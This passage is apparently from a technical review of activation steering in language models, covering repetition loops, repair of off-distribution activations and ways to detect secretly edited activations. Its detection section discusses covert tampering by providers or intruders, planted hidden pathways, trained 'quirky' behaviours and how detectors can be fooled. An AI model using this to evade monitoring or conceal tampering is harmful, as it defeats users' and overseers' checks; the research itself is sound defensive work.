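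### Loops with different causes

The same repeated text can come from different internal processes. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared two kinds of loop in unedited Pythia models. They prompted the models with the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences and used greedy decoding. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, about 82% of these prompts led to repetition. They then built a second set of prompts, each containing two copies of one of the repeated passages. Both sets led to the same loops, but loops from the first set began spontaneously after normal text, while those from the second continued a pattern already in the prompt.

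| | Spontaneous repetition | Repetition prompted by context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence at the start | High | Low, then rises sharply |
| Attention heads | Many contribute a little | A few contribute strongly, and some oppose the loop |
| Effect of random sampling | The repeated content often changes | The same content tends to persist |

Two attention heads contributed both to spontaneous loops and to loops from prompts that already contained two copies of the repeated text. In spontaneous loops, the heads reached full strength about two cycles later, by which time the model had written two copies itself. Copying circuits can therefore sustain a loop that began for another reason.

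Part of the difference in initial confidence may come from how Mahaut and Franzon selected the prompts. They kept a normal sentence only if greedy decoding turned it into a loop, so the first repeated passage already consisted of tokens to which the model assigned the highest probability. The difference in attention heads is harder to explain this way, but it was less clear in the smallest model, and the measurements on the largest were less precise.

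A loop caused by steering could begin in either of these ways, or the edit could impose the repeated token directly. If the edit imposes the token, its probability should be high from the first copy, whereas if copying is responsible, the probability should start lower and rise with each repeat. Mahaut and Franzon didn't steer their models, so their results can't show which pattern an oversteered model follows.

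It is also unclear why models learn to copy so readily. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two explanations, one based on repetition in the training text and the other on circuits such as induction heads. Both may be part of the same process, since repetition in the training text affects whether induction heads form.

Models can loop even when no one edits their activations. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found little looping in several instruction-tuned models but severe looping in reasoning models. A steering experiment on a reasoning model therefore needs an unsteered run for comparison. Otherwise, researchers may blame the edit for loops that would have happened anyway.

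Abnormal activations during a loop may also result from the repetition rather than cause it. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (2026) links loops to a geometric collapse in the path of a model's internal states. To show that an off-distribution state caused a loop, researchers would have to measure the state before the repetition began.

A repetition penalty can break a loop, but it can also distort ordinary text. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) found that a penalty of at least 1.15 helped in several cases. But a penalty of 1.30 turned "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus", because the model had already used the normal wording.

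### Whether edited states build up in the cache

Edited states might damage later text even without any visible repetition, because steering at every token keeps adding altered entries to the cache.

The simplest form of accumulation has a limit, because attention takes a weighted average. Suppose every edited token's value contains the same extra vector u, the prompt has 100 unedited tokens, and a head attends equally to all tokens. After the model generates 10 edited tokens, the head's output contains about 9% of u. After 400, it contains 80%. The disturbance grows as the answer gets longer, but it can't exceed 100% of u in that head.

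The number of layers also limits how many times a disturbance can move from one token to a later one. Each move happens through attention and takes the information up to the next layer, so a disturbance added after layer 15 of a 32-layer model can make at most 17 moves before it reaches the output. Only the generated text can carry its effects back to the first layer, which lets an error in the text influence an unlimited number of later steps. If the error stays in the cache, further edits have to keep renewing it.

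Vitenko's experiments show that the effects of sparse edits need not accumulate. His steering almost completely removed paragraphs that began with doubts such as "Wait", and the effect stayed at 99% to 100% up to the 50th paragraph. Repetition decreased as the steered answers went on. When he tested directly for an effect through the cache alone, he found almost none. But he steered only at paragraph breaks, about 3% to 5% of tokens, and notes that other researchers found incoherent output after a few turns when they edited every token.

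The evidence on dense edits in longer conversations is mixed. In tests by Herbster and colleagues, uniform addition produced the most repetition of any method. The method in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* also adds a vector at every generated token, but it first removes the parts of the vector that reflect unrelated differences such as topic or style. Its combined score for concept and fluency stayed at 80% over 20 turns, while other steering methods drifted. A well-chosen vector can therefore leave many edited states in the cache without causing collapse.

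In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison by steering Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity with the same vector and strength while varying which tokens they edited. One method chose tokens at random, and another used a controller that steered more often when recent tokens had stayed far from the target behavior.

| Tokens steered | How they were selected | Perplexity | Repetition of three-word sequences |
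| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | — | 23.0 | 0.01 |
| 50% | Random | 30.2 | 0.04 |
| 50% | Controller | 23.9 | 0.01 |
| 80% | Random | 39.9 | 0.09 |
| 80% | Controller | 26.5 | 0.02 |
| All | — | 41.2 | 0.09 |

At 80%, both methods put about the same number of edited states into the cache, but random selection did far more damage, so the number of edited states can't explain the difference. The controller tends to avoid tokens that already match the target, which may prevent overshoot. All the runs restored activation norms, limited feature values and used a repetition penalty, so the damage might be greater without these protections.

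The position of the edits also matters. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) looked for the highest steering factor that did not corrupt each model's output.

| Tokens edited | Highest factor, Gemma | Highest factor, Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Prompt and output tokens | 3 | 3 |

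Editing every output token had the same limit as editing a single token. The limit should have been much lower if accumulation during generation were the main problem. Editing the whole prompt was far more harmful, perhaps because it left the model with no unedited record of what the user asked. This suggests that an intact prompt protects the answer, but it doesn't rule out harm through the cache, because editing the prompt also filled the cache with edited states before the first output token.

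### Damage carried by the text

Degenerate text in the context can lead a model to produce more of it, even after the activation edits stop. Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, built an art installation in which Llama 3.2 3B endlessly continues a sea story from its own output. They took sequences of ten generated passages and had the model write the next one without steering. An AI judge rated 82% of the continuations as clean when all ten passages were clean, and 28% when all ten were degenerate.

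The model received only text, so this effect didn't require edited states in the cache. Detecting and resampling degenerate continuations raised the share of clean continuations by 15 percentage points when the context contained degenerate passages. However, "degenerate" also included passages that drifted from the story, so these figures don't measure loops alone. Degenerate contexts may also have come from parts of the story that were harder to continue.

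An experiment could separate the effect of the repeated text from the effect of edited states in the cache. Researchers could steer a model until it starts to loop, stop steering, and continue the text in two runs. One run would keep the existing cache, and the other would compute a new cache from the same text without steering. If only the run with the new cache recovered fluent writing, the edited states in the old cache would be sustaining the loop. If both runs kept looping, the repeated text would be enough to sustain it. If both recovered, the loop must have depended on continued steering.

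*LoopGuard* (2026) proposes breaking loops in unsteered models by changing the cache during generation. A repeated passage leaves many similar entries in the cache even when nobody has edited an activation. If a cache intervention stopped a loop in a steered model, it might have worked by removing those entries, so it would not prove that the steering edits had corrupted the cache.

### Steering only early tokens

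There may be little reason to keep steering once the beginning of an answer establishes the desired behavior. *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* found that steering only early tokens reduced collapse while preserving the effect on behavior. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* proposes starting with a high steering strength and gradually reducing it.

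Both approaches rely on the model continuing in the direction set by its first words, as it did when Zhu and Zhu steered for only a short span. Both also stop disturbing later activations directly and limit the number of edited states in the cache, so their benefit doesn't show whether the direct disturbance or the edited cache states cause collapse.

The point at which steering ends still matters because repetition can reinforce itself without the edit. If the model is writing normal sentences when steering ends, it can continue from them with unedited activations, but if it has already repeated a phrase several times, its copying circuits may keep the loop going.

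## Whether returning activations to the normal range restores fluency

Stopping an edit early ends both the disturbance to the activations and the push toward the concept, so the resulting gain in fluency doesn't show that unnatural activations cause the damage. Repair methods test this more directly by keeping the edit but adjusting the edited activation to be more like a natural one. If leaving the natural range causes the damage, this adjustment should restore fluency while preserving the edit's intended effect.

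A repair can also seem to work by weakening the edit. Suppose a steered model averages 1.0 for concept and 0.7 for fluency at strength 1, and 0.7 for concept and 1.2 for fluency at strength 0.8. A repair that removes a fifth of the edit at strength 1 would raise fluency to 1.2 but lower the concept score to 0.7, the same result as steering at strength 0.8. A fair comparison therefore measures fluency at equal concept scores, usually by running steering with and without the repair at many strengths and plotting concept against fluency. Weakening the edit only moves a result along the same curve, so a repair that lifts the whole curve must do more than weaken the edit.

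Some theories of steering assume, rather than show, that moving activations off the manifold damages a model. *Why Steering Works* (2026), for example, includes a factor that lowers the model's capability as steering pushes its activations off the manifold.

### A generative model of natural activations

In February 2026, *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* introduced a way to repair off-distribution activations using a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into samples resembling its training data. Diffusion models usually generate images, but this one generates activations. The researchers trained it on one billion residual-stream activations from the middle layer of Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, recorded while the models processed web text. They included every token except the beginning-of-sequence marker.

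During training, they mix a natural activation z₀ with random noise ε:

z = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

The noise level t varies between 0 and 1. The meta-model receives z and t and learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. Moving against the predicted direction in small steps turns noise into something like a natural activation.

The repair of a steered activation starts partway through this process:

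1. Add the steering vector as usual.
2. Standardize each coordinate by subtracting its natural mean and dividing by its natural standard deviation.
3. Mix the result with an equal share of random noise (t = 0.5).
4. Remove the noise with the meta-model in 20 steps.
5. Reverse the standardization and pass the activation to the next layer.

The noise hides fine detail, which the meta-model replaces with detail typical of natural activations. More noise allows larger corrections but also erases more of the edit.

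If natural activations were Gaussian, a perfectly trained meta-model would, on average, multiply an activation's displacement from the mean along each independent direction by s/√(s² + 1), where s is the natural standard deviation in that direction after step 2. Suppose an edit adds 6 along a direction with s = 3 and 6 along a direction with s = 0.1. The repair would keep 5.7 of the first amount and 0.6 of the second. It would remove nearly all of the edit in the direction where activations hardly vary, but it would also slightly weaken the rest, so comparing repaired and unrepaired edits at the same nominal strength would be unfair.

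The learned distribution is only approximate. The researchers measured the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of activations. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the distance was 5.93 between generated and real activations and 2.60 between two samples of real ones. SAE reconstructions had a distance of 6.91. Repair also slightly worsened that model's predictions when applied to unedited activations, raising cross-entropy by 0.05.

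### Concept and fluency after the repair

The researchers tested the repair on 500 randomly chosen SAE features, on three personas (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating) and on positive and negative sentiment. They varied the edit strength and graded the outputs for both concept and fluency. In all three tests, repaired edits expressed the concept more strongly than unrepaired ones at the same fluency. The paper plots the results as curves but doesn't tabulate them. Its sample outputs come from pairs of strengths with equal or similar fluency.

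| Test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model | Strength without repair | Strength with repair | Fluency without and with repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evil persona | 2.0 | 3.0 | 34 and 34 out of 100 |
| Positive sentiment | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 and 2.6 (lower is better) |
| SAE features | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.56 and 0.65 out of 2 |

(The strengths for sentiment and SAE features are multiples of the average activation norm.)

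In one sentiment example, the models continued the text "as a young child,". The unrepaired model repeated a sentence about being a very good student. The repaired model began a story about a little girl and did not repeat itself, even though its edit was a third stronger.

Weakening alone can't explain these results, because the repair improved the tradeoff between concept and fluency. This is the strongest evidence here that unnatural activations cause some of the damage. But much of the damage remained. Fluency was only 34 out of 100, and the repaired persona's answers still drifted into ungrammatical lists of screams and despair.

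The quality of the meta-model also mattered. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the researchers trained meta-models with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters. Those trained with more computation gave better results on positive sentiment, improving both concept and fluency. We would expect this if the benefit comes from modeling the natural distribution more accurately. However, a better meta-model also keeps more of the original activation's information, which could improve the text by itself.

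The repair helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the activation, about twice the relative strength that worked best in the Eiffel Tower experiment. The meta-model results therefore provide more evidence about badly oversteered models than about the point where fluency first breaks down.

The gain has two other possible explanations. The repair changes the direction of the edit, so it may remove parts of a poor steering vector that are unrelated to the concept. It also adds fresh noise at every token, which might disrupt loops much as random sampling can. The comparisons with plain steering can't rule out either explanation. A run with the same amount of noise but no meta-model would test the second.

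### Setting the strength from natural activations

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025, *In-Distribution Steering*) try to prevent unnatural activations by choosing a separate steering strength for each token and layer. They compute a difference-of-means vector from prompts on which the model already shows the desired behavior and prompts on which it doesn't. They then project the activations onto the directions of greatest variance, keeping 40% of the total variance, and measure Mahalanobis distance from the activations for the first set of prompts.

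The strength α is the largest value that keeps the steered activation within the 95th percentile of that group's distances. Since the squared distance is quadratic in α, a formula gives this value directly. If no value brings the activation within the limit, the method uses the one that brings it closest. The method edits only layers where v separates the two groups well.

For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates, each measured in standard deviations from the desired group's mean, and the limit is 2.5. The steering vector (1, 0) changes only the first coordinate.

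| Original activation | Strength | Steered activation | Distance from the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (−5, 1.5) | 7 | (2, 1.5) | 2.5 |
| (1, 1.5) | 1 | (2, 1.5) | 2.5 |
| (4, 1.5) | −2 | (2, 1.5) | 2.5 |
| (−5, 3) | 5 | (0, 3) | 3 |

The method avoids overshoot and pulls back an activation that is already too far along v. But it can move activations only along v, so the last activation stays outside the limit.

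Vogels and colleagues tested six models on open-ended answers about hallucination, refusal and a preference for immediate rewards. They compared their method with adding v at a fixed strength. The effect in the table is the share of answers that steering corrected, out of those that lacked the desired behavior.

| Model | Effect, adaptive | Effect, fixed at 1 | Perplexity, adaptive | Perplexity, fixed at 1 |
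| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 0.41 | 5.96 | 5.54 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.43 | 0.29 | 5.73 | 5.15 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.60 | 0.26 | 3.63 | 2.96 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.26 | 3.69 | 3.20 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.55 | 0.35 | 4.88 | 4.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.33 | 4.60 | 4.13 |

The adaptive method produced both a larger effect and higher perplexity in every model. A stronger edit could produce the same pattern, so these averages don't show that staying in distribution protects fluency. The only other fixed strength tested was 1.5, and two fixed strengths are too few to trace a curve of effect against perplexity.

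The comparison is fairer where the adaptive method and a fixed strength had nearly equal effects, and in those cases the adaptive method had no consistent advantage in perplexity. On refusal, the two methods' effects were within 0.01 of each other in Gemma-2-2B and both Qwen models, and the fixed strength had lower perplexity in all three. In Gemma-2-2B, perplexity was 6.86 with the fixed strength and 7.85 with the adaptive method. The test on immediate rewards gave the opposite result in Gemma-2-2B. Both the adaptive method and a fixed strength of 1.5 had an effect of 0.22, but perplexity was 3.98 with the adaptive method and 4.26 with the fixed strength.

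The adaptive method did much better than MERA, an earlier method that raises the projection to a preset level whenever it falls below that level. In Llama-3.1-8B, MERA's perplexity on refusal reached 27.5, compared with 5.4 for the adaptive method. In Gemma-2-2B, MERA's average strength was 0.28 on both refusal and immediate rewards, but its perplexity was 18.1 on refusal and 3.9 on immediate rewards. The adaptive method used less strength on refusal, where MERA's text collapsed, averaging 0.12 compared with 0.33 on immediate rewards. This suggests that distance from natural activations can help predict how strongly a model can be steered before its text degrades.

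Vogels and colleagues also varied the distance limit in Gemma-2-2B. A looser limit slightly increased the steering effect, but they didn't report how it changed perplexity. That comparison would have tested more directly whether the limit helps fluency.

### Three fluency guards switched on together

*A Coin Flip Per Token* combines steering with three guards. The first restores the activation's original length, the second clamps its projection onto the steering vector to a fixed range, and the third penalizes repetition during decoding. In a test of reducing toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, turning on all three together lowered perplexity from about 82 to 30 and reduced repetition of three- and four-word sequences by about two thirds.

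This large improvement is weak evidence about whether unnatural activations caused the repetition, because the repetition penalty doesn't change the edited activation and would reduce repetition whatever its cause. Restoring the activation's length probably contributed little, since Aparin and Gaintseva found that doing so after adding a fixed vector made little difference.

The clamp moves activations back toward their usual range, but it can weaken the edit. The experiments used a strength of 35 for this task and a range of 0 to 40. If a token starts with a projection of 10, an upward edit would take it to 45 and a downward edit to −25. The clamp would limit these values to 40 and 0, so the projection would move by 30 or 10 instead of 35.

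The paper says it applies the same steering effect with and without the guards, but it gives no toxicity scores for either condition. The same nominal edit can have different effects once the guards change it. Testing every combination of the three guards and measuring toxicity each time would show which guards matter and whether any of them weakens steering.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares clamping with addition more carefully by matching the projections they produce. The experiment steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct toward one of two conflicting instructions, such as answering in JSON or in plain text. The main measure of success peaked at 0.530 with addition and 0.522 with clamping. At matched projections, the two methods produced almost the same behavior. This suggests that clamping can preserve coherence without weakening the steering, though in this experiment it did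 so mainly at extreme strengths.

### An architecture that discards weak components

A model could also remove unnatural components during its ordinary computation. Mack, Tou and colleagues trained transformers with a bottleneck before every feed-forward block in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026). In their steering test, the bottleneck selected 48 features from a fixed set of about 35,000 and passed only those to the block. The feature directions are nearly perpendicular, with pairwise cosines of at most about 0.04.

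Selecting only the strongest features can filter out a disturbance that is spread over many directions. In a simplified example with 2,048 dimensions, a random vector of length 10 changes a typical feature's score by about 10/√2,048 = 0.22. If a feature needs a score of 1 to be selected, most inactive features will remain unselected. A vector of the same length along one feature raises that feature's score by 10, so that feature is selected. But the filtering is incomplete because the disturbance remains in the residual stream, where attention blocks can still read it.

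Mack and colleagues steered a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the bottleneck model toward 100 concepts. They compared it with an ordinary transformer of the same size and similar predictive performance, which they steered with SAE features. An AI judge graded the outputs from 0 to 2 on concept and on fluency. The highest concept score was about 0.23 for the bottleneck model and 0.18 for the ordinary one. Fluency also fell less steeply in the bottleneck model as steering strength increased.

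The comparison does plot concept against fluency, but the researchers also edited the two models differently. They edited every layer of the bottleneck model weakly and one layer of the ordinary model strongly, because each method worked best for its model. Spreading an edit over many layers might itself protect fluency. But in the ordinary model, spreading the edit worked worse than editing one layer, which fits the idea that each bottleneck removes disturbance caused by earlier edits. Mack and colleagues didn't measure how much of the disturbance the bottlenecks discarded. Both models' concept scores were also very low, so the result provides little evidence about strong, successful steering.

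### Following the shape of natural activations

A different approach keeps the activation in its natural range throughout the edit. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a curved surface to the activations that a model produces for questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Steering along this surface gave outputs closer to natural ones than steering in a straight line did. The researchers also started from a path of natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce them. The activation path they found coincided with the one along the surface.

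The reverse test is useful because the activations don't have to be natural at the start. Its result suggests that natural activations and natural outputs occur together, at least for simple, ordered concepts such as weekdays. The test doesn't measure whether long answers stay fluent.

The results for emotions are less clear. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that activations for negative, neutral and positive emotions lie along a curve, so the researchers tried steering toward negative emotion by way of the neutral point. With this detour, the share of recognizable English words in the output rose from 46.0% to 53.2%, but the increase is only about 1.4 times its standard error, and the researchers call the effect on coherence inconclusive. The share of expletives stayed about the same, at 41% and 43%, so there is no sign that the detour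 weakened the negative steering. When they used the same detour toward positive emotion, the score for that emotion fell from 7.88 to 6.70. Those texts were already coherent without the detour, so it weakened the steering without improving fluency.

Grant and colleagues tested whether an edit has to move activations away from natural ones to work. When they trained the intervention that copies coordinates between runs, they added a penalty for distance from natural activations. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty reduced this distance without changing the intervention's accuracy, so at least some of the distance was unnecessary for the intended effect. However, this comparison measured accuracy on a task rather than fluency.

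### What a partial recovery leaves unexplained

If a repair restores only part of the lost fluency, the remaining damage may come from unnatural activations that the repair didn't fully correct. The meta-model learned an approximate distribution, and it processes each activation without the rest of the text. It could turn a steered activation into one that is natural at the end of a horror story even if the model is in the middle of a recipe. The activation would be normal by itself but not in combination with the activations of earlier tokens, which later layers access through attention.

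Natural activations can also lead to bad text. Web pages contain lists, spam and repeated passages, so the natural range includes the states a model enters when it continues them. Once a steered model has written the same phrase several times, a state that favors repeating it again is a normal response to that text. A repair could therefore make every activation natural without stopping the repetition. This is less of a problem if the repair starts at the first token, because it may prevent the first repeats.

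Some loss of fluency may come from the goal itself, since answering a question about business ideas while bringing in the Eiffel Tower can be awkward even for a model that works normally. Prompting is a useful comparison because a prompted model's activations are natural by definition. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, prompting was about twice as fluent as additive steering. If returning a steered model's activations to the normal range made it as fluent as the prompted model at the same concept score, unnatural activations could explain the whole gap. If the steered model remained less fluent, the remaining gap could come from an incomplete repair or from a steering vector that represents the concept poorly.

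Another control would test whether a repair restores fluency by making the activation more natural. For each repaired activation, researchers could construct a second one with the same projection onto the steering vector and the same distance from the original activation, but with its other components in unnatural directions. If only the natural version restored fluency, neither weaker steering nor a smaller distance from the original could explain the benefit. If both versions worked equally well, the benefit would not depend on the meta-model having learned the distribution of natural activations.

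## Detecting edited activations from outside the model

Someone who receives text from a model on another party's server usually can't inspect the activations behind it. To detect an edit, they have to rely on signals from outside the model, unless the model has been trained to report steering itself, as in *Steering Awareness* (2025).

### Who could alter activations

A hosting provider has the easiest access to a model's activations because it runs the model on its own hardware. *TOPLOC* (2025) points out that a provider could secretly lower numerical precision, fine-tune the model or add a hidden prompt. Adding a steering vector takes no more access than those changes. An intruder could also add one. *TensorCommitments* (2026) considers attackers who alter weights, activations or prompts through compromised servers or code injected into the serving software.

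Hardware faults can also alter activations. In a soft error, radiation, voltage noise or aging flips a bit in a number the model is using. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) lists incoherent text, drift in meaning and abrupt failure among the results, all of which can also be signs of oversteering.

A customer typically sees only text, though some services also return output probabilities. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) considers a customer who can send prompts and compare the answers with those of a trusted copy of the model, but cannot see logits or weights and is limited to a few hundred output tokens per audit. A dishonest provider might recognize published test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. A server's operator can record internal states, but an intruder who controls the serving software could falsify those records.

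Most published detection tests involve hardware faults, reduced precision, prompt injection or behavior learned in training, so their error rates indicate only roughly how well the same methods would detect steering.

### Signs in the text

Counting repeated phrases requires only the text and detects loops, but an edit that works well may not cause any. In an example from *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, a Llama model steered toward scientific testing methods kept repeating "the determination of the method for". After a repair that moved the activations back toward natural ones, the steered model wrote a readable sentence about official testing methods. A repetition count would flag only the first answer, although both came from steered activations.

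The main limit on detecting edits from text is that an effective edit can leave the text fluent. Visible degradation is a sign that an edit is too strong. Vitenko's edits cut the length of math answers by almost half with little loss of accuracy, and a customer without a normal answer for comparison would have had no reason to suspect an edit.

Text can also degrade when no one has edited the activations. Some reasoning models loop on their own. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's serving software that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen. The bug produced Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts and went unnoticed for weeks.

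More elaborate text statistics can raise many false alarms. *Grading the Graders* (2026) tested a detector for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in the input change a model's behavior. The detector first reached an AUROC of 0.82. (AUROC is the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) But with realistically varied inputs, it flagged 92% of normal answers. Comparing each answer only with normal answers to the same test prompt lowered the false alarm rate to 30%, and the detector still caught every strong attack.

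Attacks that left no trace in the text were caught 60% of the time. If the false alarm rate was 30%, they were only twice as likely as normal answers to raise an alarm. Steering that changes an answer's slant without changing its style might be similarly hard to detect.

### Output probabilities

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A strong edit can raise entropy by shrinking the gaps between logits, or lower it by making one token almost certain. Entropy also varies in normal text, because the opening of a story allows many next words and a familiar quotation allows few. An entropy check therefore needs a baseline from similar prompts.

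A defender with a trusted copy of the model can use the copy to measure the perplexity of the provider's text, as Louapre did with steered answers. But a higher sampling temperature would also raise perplexity, and repetitive loops in the text could lower it.

Karvonen and colleagues tested cross-entropy, a closely related measure, as a way to check whether a provider runs a model as advertised. It detected large sampling bugs, wrong temperatures and quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. For some changes, including quantization, it needed about 5 to 10 times as many tokens as their own method. It is also easy to manipulate because it reduces the text to one average. When they adjusted a quantized model's sampling to match the expected average, detection fell to near chance.

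### Checks on length and range

A defender who can read internal states might first check their norms. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the vector that worked raised the activation norm by about 13%. Aparin and Gaintseva found that natural norms at a later layer of the same model have a standard deviation of 8% of their mean. If the same is true at the edited layer, the increase is 1.7 standard deviations, and about 5% of unedited tokens would exceed that level.

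Averaging over many tokens makes the test stronger. If tokens vary independently, the average of 100 has a tenth of the standard deviation of a single token, so the same increase becomes 17 standard deviations. But a change of topic could also shift the average, and an edit that preserves length would leave it unchanged.

Range checks test individual numbers instead of the whole vector's length, and they work well against severe hardware faults. In the common 16-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768, whereas flipping the lowest bit changes it by only 0.0005. *FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) records the smallest and largest values in selected layers while the model produces its first token, then doubles these bounds and clips any later value outside the wider range.

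The tests covered seven models and more than 11 million injected faults. The method reduced the share of faults that led to a wrong answer by 92.92% on average and added 3.42% to the running time. In the worst case without protection, 9.79% of faults led to a wrong answer, and the method lowered this to 0.27%.

Good bounds are hard to choose because natural activations also contain very large values. When Sun and colleagues took the bounds from a different dataset, clipping spoiled 1.09% to 1.81% of correct, fault-free answers. Without protection, a single-bit fault spoils about 0.92% to 3.03% of answers. Badly chosen bounds could therefore do far more harm than the faults, because clipping applies to every request and only a few requests suffer a fault.

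A range check would probably miss ordinary steering because no single value becomes extreme. For example, a steering vector of length 8 spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates changes each one by 0.125, while a typical coordinate of an activation with norm 15 has a magnitude of about 0.23.

Checks on a model's weights don't detect activation edits, since steering leaves the weights unchanged. *LM-Fix* (2025) detects nearly all single-bit changes to weights. Most of the changes it misses are in the least significant bits and don't meaningfully affect perplexity.

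### Distance from natural activations

Mahalanobis distance can detect unnatural combinations of coordinates, but as shown earlier, it can miss even a large edit along one direction. Unusual but legitimate text can also raise the distance if the reference sample contains nothing like it.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this distance and many other scores. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when the name came from another group, such as Bob. They fitted the detectors to easy questions with names from the first group, which served as the normal cases. They then tested whether the detectors could identify when a model was using the faulty rule on harder questions with new names. The table gives the average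 AUROC over the tasks.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor (how isolated an activation is from its neighbors) | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Number of active SAE features never seen in normal examples | not reported | 0.737 |
| Probability density learned by a neural network | not reported | 0.581 |
| Quantum entropy (a distance that also uses unlabeled test data) | 0.936 | 0.791 |

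Detector performance depended heavily on the task. Averaged over detectors, the AUROC for addition was 0.864 in Mistral and 0.932 in Llama, but for judging sentiment it was near chance in both. For questions about city populations, it was 0.909 in Mistral and 0.494 in Llama. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

A harmless change in the data may also have worsened the detectors' performance. On one set of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy examples and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Mistral's average AUROC on this set was only 0.524.

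All the activations in this experiment came from real prompts, so the scores don't show how well the detectors would find activations that no prompt can produce. A strong edit might be easier to detect than a learned change of behavior. Detectors of this kind can also miss activations that someone has optimized to look normal.

Edits may be easier to detect in the changes between layers than in the activations themselves. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) scores these changes at every layer and combines the scores with a Mahalanobis distance. Suppose a layer normally adds a vector of length 4.5 to a residual stream of length 15. If a perpendicular steering vector of length 8 enters at the same point, the total change has length 9.2, about twice the usual. This would be easier to notice than the 13% increase in the stream's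 norm. But small edits spread across many layers would cause smaller changes at each one, and the monitor has to record the change at the point where the edit occurs.

Another approach builds a reference specific to the suspect model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a second model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. A large mismatch on a new prompt then suggests that the suspect model is doing something it doesn't normally do. This could reveal an edit that is active only for certain requests, but not one that is always active, because the second model would learn to reproduce it.

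### Attention sinks as a signal

A monitor could also track how much attention the first token receives, although a normal level doesn't rule out tampering. This check would have detected Li's clamping of massive activations in Llama-3-8B, but not in GPT-2 or Pythia, where the first token remained an attention sink.

A disturbed attention sink doesn't prove that the activations were edited, because copying and long runs of one word also change sink patterns in unedited models. No published test appears to measure how well sink patterns distinguish steered runs from normal ones.

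### Detecting the wrong mechanism

Pernicious divergence is harder to detect than a large edit because the output is correct and only the computation that produces it is abnormal. In September 2026, Liu and Chen created cases with known answers by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every unedited test prompt but could become active when an edit pushed later activations outside their usual range.

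Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million edits, including copied activations and difference-of-means steering, on two tasks. In one, the model chose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chose between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". They labeled an edit a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the intended answer but the answer changed back when they switched off the planted pathways.

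One comparison of several detectors included two that measured how far an edited activation was from its nearest natural neighbors, or from a flat surface fitted through them. Grant and colleagues' algorithm isolates the unnatural part of the edited activation, adds it to natural activations and measures how much the output changes.

In their own test, Liu and Chen rerun the model with every later feed-forward neuron limited to the range seen in natural runs that gave the same answer, and measure how much of the preference for that answer disappears. For example, suppose an edit makes the model prefer "she" by 4 logits, and the limits reduce this to 1. The score is the lost preference divided by the typical natural preference, so if the latter is 3 logits, the score is (4 − 1)/3 = 1. In a variant, they first move each later layer's activations onto a surface fitted through nearby natural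 ones.

The table shows the range of AUROC values across models and tasks for separating wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. In the last column, each neuron's activation stayed within its natural range, and only the combination of activations was abnormal.

| Detector | Some neurons leave their range | All neurons stay in range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to neighbors or fitted surface | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
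| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' algorithm | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Limiting later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Limiting later neurons after moving to the surface | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

On the pronoun task, the neighbor and surface distances scored below chance for every model, between 0.21 and 0.46. Wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can change the answer through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. Reversing the scores wouldn't solve the problem, because on the verb task the two distances scored near chance in both Pythia models.

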